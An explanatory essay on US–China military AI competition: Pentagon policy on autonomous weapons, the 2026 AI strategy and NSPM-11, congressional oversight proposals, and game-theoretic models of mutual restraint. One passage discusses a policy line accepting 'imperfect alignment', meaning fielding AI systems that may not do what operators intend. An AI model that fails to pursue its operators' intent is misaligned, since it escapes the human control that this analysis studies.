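# Military Competition for an AI Lead and Its Effect on Restraint in Battle

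## The aim of a lasting AI lead, and what restraint would mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence for threats, suggest targets, plan operations and steer drones. In military AI competition, rival states, chiefly the United States and China, try to do these things better than one another. A state holds a technical lead when its AI is better than any rival's, or is better integrated into its forces. American officials use "overmatch", "dominance" and "advantage" to mean much the same thing. Restraint is a state's choice not to build, field or fully use a military capability.

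Many researchers who study the risks of AI think that the pursuit of a lead wears restraint away. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state seeks a technical lead in military AI.
2. The lead has military value only if the state uses it.
3. Forgoing its use therefore looks like giving the lead up.
4. Rivals reason alike, each pointing to the others.
5. So all of them field more capable AI, faster and with fewer checks, than any of them would prefer.

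Scholars of international relations call the general pattern the security dilemma. When one state acts to feel safer, others feel less safe and take similar steps. The researchers worry that the same reasoning, applied to much more capable systems, could end in a great-power war or in humanity losing control of its future.

A lead can be valuable even if it is never used in battle. Bob Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, told an audience in November 2015 that the whole purpose of the American effort was to convince Russia and China never to fight the United States with conventional forces, according to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. On that view, the lead works by deterring rivals, which a state can do without firing its weapons but much less easily without building them. So the second step holds in a weaker form: a lead has value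 only if rivals expect the state to use it.

The conclusion also assumes that governments would prefer to move more slowly and keep more checks. A government that regards a particular check as needless bureaucracy will not think it has lost anything when competition removes that check. Competition may still make the world more dangerous in that case, but it has not forced that government to act against its preferences.

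### The American aim, from 2014 to 2026

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. He warned that America's technological advantage was eroding and announced an initiative to maintain US military dominance by fielding breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems and other technologies (*Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge*, The Japan Times, 2014). In the same speech, he pledged to stay ahead of "any potential adversary", according to the American Institute of Physics' policy bulletin.

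An "offset" makes up for an opponent's numbers with something the opponent lacks. The United States had done this with tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Work described the third offset as people and machines working together, and he listed autonomous weapons among its five building blocks. He did not expect the advantage to last forty years. He expected rivals to copy it, but thought the United States would be in good shape as long as they were still following.

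In its first AI strategy, written in 2018, the Defense Department applied the same concern to AI. It warned that Chinese and Russian investment threatened to erode American advantages, and it called for adopting AI faster. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and whose vice chair was Work, urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and advised against joining a global ban on autonomous weapons. Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, argued that the United States could not prevail in a war with China using human-operated weapons alone and would need vast numbers of autonomous ones. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that made American leadership in AI a national security goal and told agencies to use frontier models, the most capable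 general-purpose AI models of their time. He paired it with a list of prohibited uses.

President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Its replacement, which followed a Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026, uses stronger language. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump set out to maintain "technical overmatch" and to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. He promised a lasting lead, whereas Work had hoped for a head start that he would have to keep renewing.

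NSPM-11 also contains an official version of the fourth step. In it, Trump accused competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and earlier American administrations of holding back adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The memorandum still calls for testing, for systems that people can control, and for commanders who remain accountable. But Trump presented at least some of the old checks as a mistake, which is relevant to whether Washington would prefer a slower pace if it could have one.

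The most recent sign of the aim is the plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. The command needs authorization from Congress. In a memo of November 30, 2026, the officials planning it set October 1, 2027 as the date for its initial operating capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

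### What makes a weapon autonomous

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Software can take over any of these steps separately. For example, a program that spots a vehicle in drone footage automates an early step and may leave the rest to people. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends specifically on whether a person or software selects the target.

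The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Trump ordered a further update in NSPM-11. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls one subclass of autonomous weapons operator-supervised. These can attack unaided, but an operator can step in and stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

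Outside the Pentagon people more often talk about a "loop" of decisions and where the human stands in relation to it. The two vocabularies match roughly, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026):

| Pentagon term | Common phrase | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects each target or specific group before the weapon attacks | A "fire and forget" missile |
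| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | Watches and can halt an attack that the machine starts | A base defense that shoots down incoming missiles under supervision |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon | The Israeli Harpy drone |

The Harpy is a decades-old weapon. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its onboard library of enemy radars, and dives on the source. Ordinary software is enough for this, as Gregory Allen pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A weapon can therefore be autonomous with very little AI, while a missile that uses sophisticated AI to steer around defenses is semi-autonomous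 if a person chose its target.

Some cases are hard to place in the table. A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a whole class of targets such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, the directive does not make clear whether a human still selected the targets.

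US policy clearly does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often get both points wrong. The Congressional Research Service said in March 2026 that, contrary to a number of news reports, the United States does not ban these weapons. When the Pentagon reissued its directive, Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, telling reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Senior officers have misread the policy too. CSIS quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements and the four-star general who led Army Futures Command, both of whom believed in 2021 that the rules required them to keep a person in the decision. The colonel was mistaken about a kind of defensive weapon that the directive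 specifically makes easier to approve.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, arguing in a 2018 paper that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within the weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to release an autonomous weapon may satisfy the requirement without approving any individual attack. The directive does not cover weapons that act in cyberspace.

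In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write the human-judgment standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft would add requirements to the standard, including a way for operators to intervene or end an attack and a record of how the system selected its targets. It was still a committee draft at that point, and it too would leave autonomous weapons legal.

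### Four kinds of restraint

US policy contains neither a ban nor a fixed human role, so restraint in this field depends mostly on choices that officials can revise. They decide whether to develop a capability, whether to field it, whether to require human approval before it acts, and where or against whom to use it. Restraint in these decisions disadvantages a competitor to different degrees, and the argument about a race is stronger against some forms of restraint than others.

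Restraint can mean not developing a weapon at all. Work gave the plainest American example when he ruled out designing weapons that would themselves "decide what target to hit" (Breaking Defense, 2017). This seems to conflict with his 2015 list of building blocks, unless by "autonomous weapons" he had meant ones that find their own way to a target a person has chosen. He was also speaking only of what the Pentagon wanted "at this time", and a year earlier he had made an exception for events too fast for people to react to, such as cyberattacks and electronic warfare (Pellerin, 2016, *Work*).

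He also worried that others would not hold back. In remarks reported by the NZ Herald, he suggested that authoritarian governments might like weapons that act independently because they keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. Pentagon officials have since said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. A promise of restraint on those terms lasts only as long as American officials believe that their rivals are keeping to something similar.

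A military can build and test a weapon without putting it into service. The directive allows this, because most new autonomous weapons need one approval before formal development and another before fielding, and tests and exercises do not count as fielding. One possible candidate is Project Whiplash, reportedly an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Just Security lists it among projects that could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. Restraint with Whiplash would mean finishing the trials and keeping the jet skis in storage.

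A competitor gives up much less by building a weapon and shelving it than by never building it, because its engineers still learn what they need to and the weapon is ready if a rival fields one first. This kind of restraint is also hard for outsiders to recognize. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment, and it found no report of one. But the Pentagon has never said so directly, and officials have not confirmed whether they have developed any. The public record therefore does not show whether the United States has declined to build such weapons or has built some and shelved them.

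**Fielding it but requiring human approval.** This kind of restraint can depend largely on policy, as it does with the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril. Linked through Anduril's Lattice software, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a group under one operator. An Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with the operator "on the loop", there to intervene if something goes wrong. In the field, however, users have reportedly kept more control. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack or abort, which puts the human "in the loop". The Altius could serve as an autonomous weapon, but it is used as a semi-autonomous one because the people who set up the system and wrote its procedures chose to run it that way.

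The account comes from the manufacturer, so it is thin evidence of what every unit does. However, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, found the same pattern more widely. Designers of new American weapons were keeping human approval for lethal force, but minor modifications would let the weapons act alone. A state that requires this approval gives up some speed in each attack and keeps nearly all of the underlying capability. It can also drop the requirement quickly, perhaps in the middle of a war, when jamming cuts the link between drone and operator and the need for human approval stops the weapon from working.

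A rival cannot easily check whether a human must approve a drone's attacks, because the drone looks the same either way. After Libyan government forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters, a 2021 United Nations report described attacks without a data connection between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer disputed this, and outside evidence has not settled the matter. A cautious rival that has to guess will assume the other side has removed human approval, which pushes it toward doing the same.

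**Limiting where or against whom it is used.** The directive makes approval easier for supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target only "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. It also requires weapons in general to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. A weapon may act with complete autonomy within such limits. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles loses little if its defenses will not target people.

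The Senate committee's draft would add a limit of this sort by prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not take up a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, the Arms Control Association reported. The senators evidently saw no conflict between forbidding one use and promoting the others as much as possible.

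## How the aim becomes orders about speed, testing and weapons

A president's aim of a lasting lead reaches officials as deadlines, budgets and approval rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed many of these in the AI strategy issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future".

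Hegseth launched seven projects to set the pace. GenAI.mil gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Other projects are closer to combat. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work ranging from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain. Hegseth gave each project six months to produce a first demonstration.

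### What the January strategy shortens

Most of Hegseth's orders change how long a safety check may take or who has to justify a delay, and few abolish a check.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates AI across the department, to measure how quickly each of the seven projects deploys and updates its systems. The office reports the results to the deputy secretary every month. It also measures how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help their missions, and these figures will largely decide which systems get more money. These measures leave existing tests and approvals in place, but Hegseth did not ask for a measure of accidents, near misses or wrongly identified targets. A manager who spends two extra months on testing will look slow in the monthly report. The mission figures should expose a system that does not work,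 but they could easily miss one that usually works well but occasionally fails badly.

Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The rule leaves the department less time to evaluate each model itself. For weapons, it is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which requires more testing when a fielded system changes and a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. Adopting a new model every few months would repeatedly trigger those requirements. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, so the 30-day rule is much easier to follow for models that summarize intelligence or draft strike plans.

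In a passage about "blockers", Hegseth listed data sharing, security authorizations for software, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. It is not entirely clear whether he wanted to remove testing requirements or the things that delay testing. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as an obstacle, but he did not name any test to drop. For software security he asked for "reciprocity", meaning that one office accepts another's authorization instead of repeating the work. That may save time without reducing safety, as long as both offices use the software in much the same way.

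The new Barrier Removal Board has more direct power over checks. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, which may include tests and approvals that exist only as Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, and Hegseth did not exempt it from the board's power, although it is unclear whether the board can override a directive that has its own waiver procedure. Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up the board. That official also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons during development and must approve most new ones before development starts.

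Finally, Hegseth told officials to judge risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In wartime, people can die because a weapon arrives late, so commanders may reasonably accept defects that they would reject in peacetime. The instruction removes no check, but officials who follow it can accept more failures wherever a check depends on judgment. Directive 3000.09 has many such checks, including whether there is "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and whether unintended attacks are kept to "acceptable levels".

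Several smaller orders let officers hold back on AI but require them to explain why, while officers who go ahead need no explanation. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

### The sentence about "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which seems to be about AI safety. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling his department to field systems that might not do what their operators want, because he considered moving too slowly the greater risk.

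"Alignment" can also mean agreement between departments on a plan. Hegseth did not define the word, and he used related words in this everyday sense elsewhere in the strategy. He described his order as "aligned with" the president's AI plan, and he told the AI office to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his own. The disputed sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates that does not mention how AI models behave. He may have meant that officials should not wait for every office to agree.

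The technical reading also has some support. The strategy is largely about adopting commercial frontier models, and the companies that make them use "alignment" in the technical sense. "The risks of imperfect alignment" is also a more natural way to talk about AI than about offices that disagree. The text is ambiguous, so the sentence is weak evidence that the Pentagon has decided to accept misaligned AI. Under either reading, the 30-day rule is better evidence of how much risk Hegseth would tolerate, because it leaves little time to find out whether a new model behaves as intended.

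### What NSPM-11 adds

Trump signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, five months later. Like Hegseth, he demanded speed, telling agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to eliminate "unnecessary barriers". But he also required every AI technology they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

He defined a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on these properties. He also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

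The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for "these obligations", which concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Trump did not say there who answers for a mistaken strike. He used the phrase "human oversight" only once, when he accused competitors of neglecting it.

Both documents also limit the restrictions that AI suppliers can impose, through "any lawful use" contract terms in January and a contract-termination clause in June. They agree on speed too, but differ over what officials must show before fielding a model. If a new model passes its tests within a month, an official can obey both. If testing takes longer, Hegseth's strategy favors fielding the model and Trump's memorandum favors finishing the tests, and neither contains a rule for resolving the conflict. Formally, Trump's instructions should prevail, because he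 outranks Hegseth and ordered him to bring the department's policies into line with NSPM-11.

Hegseth's projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 9, almost three months before the standard testing methods were due. He also backed speed with monthly reports and a board that can waive rules, whereas Trump left the reporting requirements for AI governance to later policies. Both documents put pressure on officials to be quick, but only one requires them to test.

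### The review before an autonomous weapon enters service

The two approvals that most new autonomous weapons need come from a senior review, the main check in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense set these conditions for it in 2023:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
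| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its training allow this |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves |
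| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

At both stages they check that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI and its Responsible AI strategy. Hegseth can weaken that criterion without amending the directive. In January, under a heading about throwing out "Utopian Idealism", he ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his own strategy.

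A modified weapon may need a new review. If a unit wants its semi-autonomous drones to start choosing their own targets, for instance to get around jamming, commanders must get senior approval first unless the directive exempts the new use.

Those exemptions are fairly wide. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Neither do supervised defensive weapons that attack only equipment, including those that protect deployed drones, or weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber capabilities at all. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that other policies governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

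The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. An official who judges risks as if the country were at war will find urgent needs more easily. The waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The Barrier Removal Board cannot lift this requirement because it is in statute. But lawmakers may learn of a waiver only after it is granted, and the section gives them no power to block it.

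It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon created it, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had met the conditions for a review, or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials would not say whether any weapon had since been required to go through the review.

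Even if nobody had gone through the review, it could have worked by discouraging program managers from pursuing designs that would trigger it. At CSIS, Allen called the process "incredibly rigorous". Alternatively, the exemptions may already have covered everything the services wanted. The public record fits both explanations. If the second is correct, the review has not yet been applied to a weapon the military badly wanted, which is the case that matters most for the argument about a race.

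### The overdue update and the response in Congress

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. The update was still pending on July 24, as Just Security noted, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. The 2023 rules therefore still seem to be in force.

Trump's order gives little detail about what would change. He asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. He also ordered annual reviews of the directive. More than ten years passed between the first version and the second, so annual reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also give officials a chance to loosen the rules every year.

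A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks of a hasty revision if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. He warned that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace, and that an adversary might tamper with a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an accident (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). This is a good objection to the January strategy, in which Hegseth treated delay as the main way to lose ground to a rival, because a careless deployment can also lose ground.

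The existing directive covers weapons but not software that helps people decide what to attack, a gap that matters more as the military adopts frontier models. Just Security gave the example of "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI agents that analyze incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such agents would fit among the Pentagon's categories.

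In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed to close this gap in its version of the annual defense policy bill. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that Section 1513 would direct the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The change would cover software for planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said that the department had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran and would now need some kind of governance for them. The same bill would also set up a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

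The House version left most of the details to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft was more specific. It would write the existing senior review into law and require fail-safe mechanisms that let operators take manual control. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would supply some of the information that Hegseth's speed measures leave out. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority.

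Putting the review into statute would matter, even though the wording is familiar, because the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it and a secretary could no longer rewrite it alone. But the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to do the testing the law would require.

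*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets much of both bills as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Congress had already begun this effort in the previous year's act. As the legal research group LawAI explained, that act required a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models and a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The board cannot waive those requirements either.

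The new proposals had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. Differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Unless the final act includes the House proposal or something like it, the Pentagon can still leave planning and target-selection software outside the directive.

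### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth wants to give the aim a permanent organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command. He took a step toward it in July, when he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced the command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

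Combatant commands normally fight with forces that the Army, Navy and other services have trained and equipped. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities" too, so that it could take on some of the services' work of buying equipment and preparing forces. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component command.

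The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Hegseth compared the archers' longbows to cheap drones that can beat expensive weapons. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the team. Vincent reported that in a November 30 memo, West and his deputy gave themselves until December 4 to direct the services on robotics career fields and until January 7, 2027 to nominate a commander.

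A command may weaken restraint for longer than a strategy, which a new secretary can replace with another memo. A four-star commander whose mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly, and whose staff's careers depend on those forces, will have reasons to ask for more of these weapons and fewer limits on them no matter who is secretary.

The command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, and unmanned weapons are not necessarily autonomous. A single headquarters might also train operators more consistently than the present scattered programs. In its own draft, the Senate committee proposed a similar command whose duties would include joint training and doctrine.

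The command needs authorization from Congress, so lawmakers can attach conditions. West and his deputy planned to discuss its powers with lawmakers by the end of December. But they wrote that if Congress did not pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They apparently intend to have at least some of the command working by October 2027 whether or not Congress has acted.

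## Why a state with an advantage is reluctant to hold it back

Hegseth's orders should give American forces more AI that they could choose to withhold in battle. Some reasons they might not withhold it concern what a rival could do and are much older than AI. Others come from inside the military and would exist without a rival.

### The security dilemma

The steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have meant it, but Japan still had to worry about what the fleet could do.

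The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because even a state that only wants to keep what it has may be tempted to strike first. It is also worse when rivals cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, so building them usually causes a neighbor little alarm, whereas tanks can be used to lead an invasion or stop one. Jervis described a world with both problems as "doubly dangerous" and thought that Europe before 1914 came close to it. Leaders at the time believed that the attacker had a big advantage, and they had already planned and mobilized on that belief when fighting with trenches and machine guns soon showed it was wrong.

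Military software is even harder than tanks to classify as offensive or defensive. A program that combines radar and satellite data to track ships can help a country defend its coast or plan a surprise attack on the same ships, and an outsider who sees the computers can't tell which use is intended. Hardware still gives some clues, since a short-range gun that protects a base is plainly defensive, however advanced its software.

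In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found many Chinese requests for technology to detect American vessels on and under the sea. Finding American submarines helps China protect itself, but some of those submarines carry the nuclear missiles that deter an attack on the United States. In the 1970s, Jervis discussed the same problem with Soviet submarines. He thought it would be difficult, though not impossible, to build a force that hunted other submarines without threatening the ones that carried nuclear missiles.

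It is unclear whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, and early predictions on such matters have a poor record. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to defenders, but Jervis found that closer study supported no firm conclusion either way.

A government can understand the dilemma and still not know what kind of rival it faces. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. He overlooked how the alliance might look from Moscow. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake, treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure.

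### A game with two states

Suppose two states each have a military AI capability. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold it back or use it fully. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B holds back | B uses fully |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A uses fully** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

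Both states do best if both hold back. Yet A may still use its capability, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 4*p*, since it gets 4 if B does the same and 0 otherwise. If A uses its capability fully, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. A state that sees a 60 percent chance of restraint by its rival should therefore still use its capability fully.

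Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. They can fail to catch the stag even though they all want it.

The threshold depends heavily on a state's payoff from using its capability while its rival holds back. If that payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, *p* must be above 0.8. If it is above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by using its capability whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to mutual use (2 each).

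The United States and China could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Trump's aim of "technical overmatch" over every adversary suggests that he would rather have an advantage than see both sides hold back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunt seems to better describe competition over weapons that could easily backfire on their user. The two governments could be in a prisoner's dilemma over drone swarms and a stag hunt over AI that nobody can reliably control.

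Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited did most to drive the security dilemma. If holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0 in the table, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. For example, opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought that America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The claim that a large lead in AI gives more time for safety rests on the same reasoning.

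Officials can also miss the case for restraint by leaving mutual restraint out of the options they compare. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis pointed out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Anyone who removes the 4s from the table above will reach the same conclusion about AI.

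### When the game repeats

Rivals usually face each other for decades, so a state that exploits its rival's restraint today can expect the rival to respond. Using the capability is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma that states play only once, but Jervis noted that this is no longer true if they expect to keep playing indefinitely.

The repeated game needs four symbols:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a state gets in a round when it uses its capability and its rival holds back.
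- *R*, the reward, is what each state gets when both hold back.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both use their capabilities.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is what a payoff in the next round is worth today, as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is lower for leaders who care less about the future or who doubt that the rivalry will last.

Suppose each state holds back until the other breaks the arrangement, and then uses its capability in every later round. A state that always holds back gets *R* each time, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A state that breaks the arrangement gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Comparing the two totals shows that holding back is at least as good when

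*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In a new set of payoffs with *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the discount factor must be at least 1/3 if *T* is 4 and at least 3/5 if *T* is 6. The more a state could gain from a single breach, the more it has to care about the future to resist.

This assumes that the rival notices a breach in time to respond in the next round. If the cheating state receives *T* for two rounds before the rival responds, *δ*² must reach the threshold instead of *δ*. The minimum discount factor then rises from 0.33 to 0.58 when *T* is 4, and from 0.60 to 0.77 when *T* is 6. Slow detection is a realistic worry for military AI. Years after the Kargu-2 attacks in Libya, outsiders still do not know whether the drone chose its own targets.

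Jervis suggested inspections, which expose cheating sooner, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a state loses little if its rival cheats on one. Neither helps much if a single round could settle the contest. A government that expects its advantage to be decisive has less reason to fear what its rival will do afterwards.

### A lead that will not last

In these games, neither state's strength changes over time. But in practice, rivals tend to copy a technical lead, as Work expected them to do with the third offset. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* why a state might act before its advantage fades.

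When a strong state and a weaker but rising one want the same territory, war would destroy part of its value, so both could do better by dividing it peacefully. The rising state would like to avoid war by promising the stronger one generous terms for years to come. But once the balance of power has shifted, the rising state will be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. The stronger state foresees this and may prefer to fight while it is still likely to win. Even if the rising state is sincere today, its later leaders will have every reason to renegotiate.

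In the simplest case, let *d* be the fraction of the disputed value that war would destroy. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning if the declining state waits. A declining state that gives enough weight to the future prefers war now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a tenth of the value, an expected shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy 30 percent, the shift must be about 43 points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

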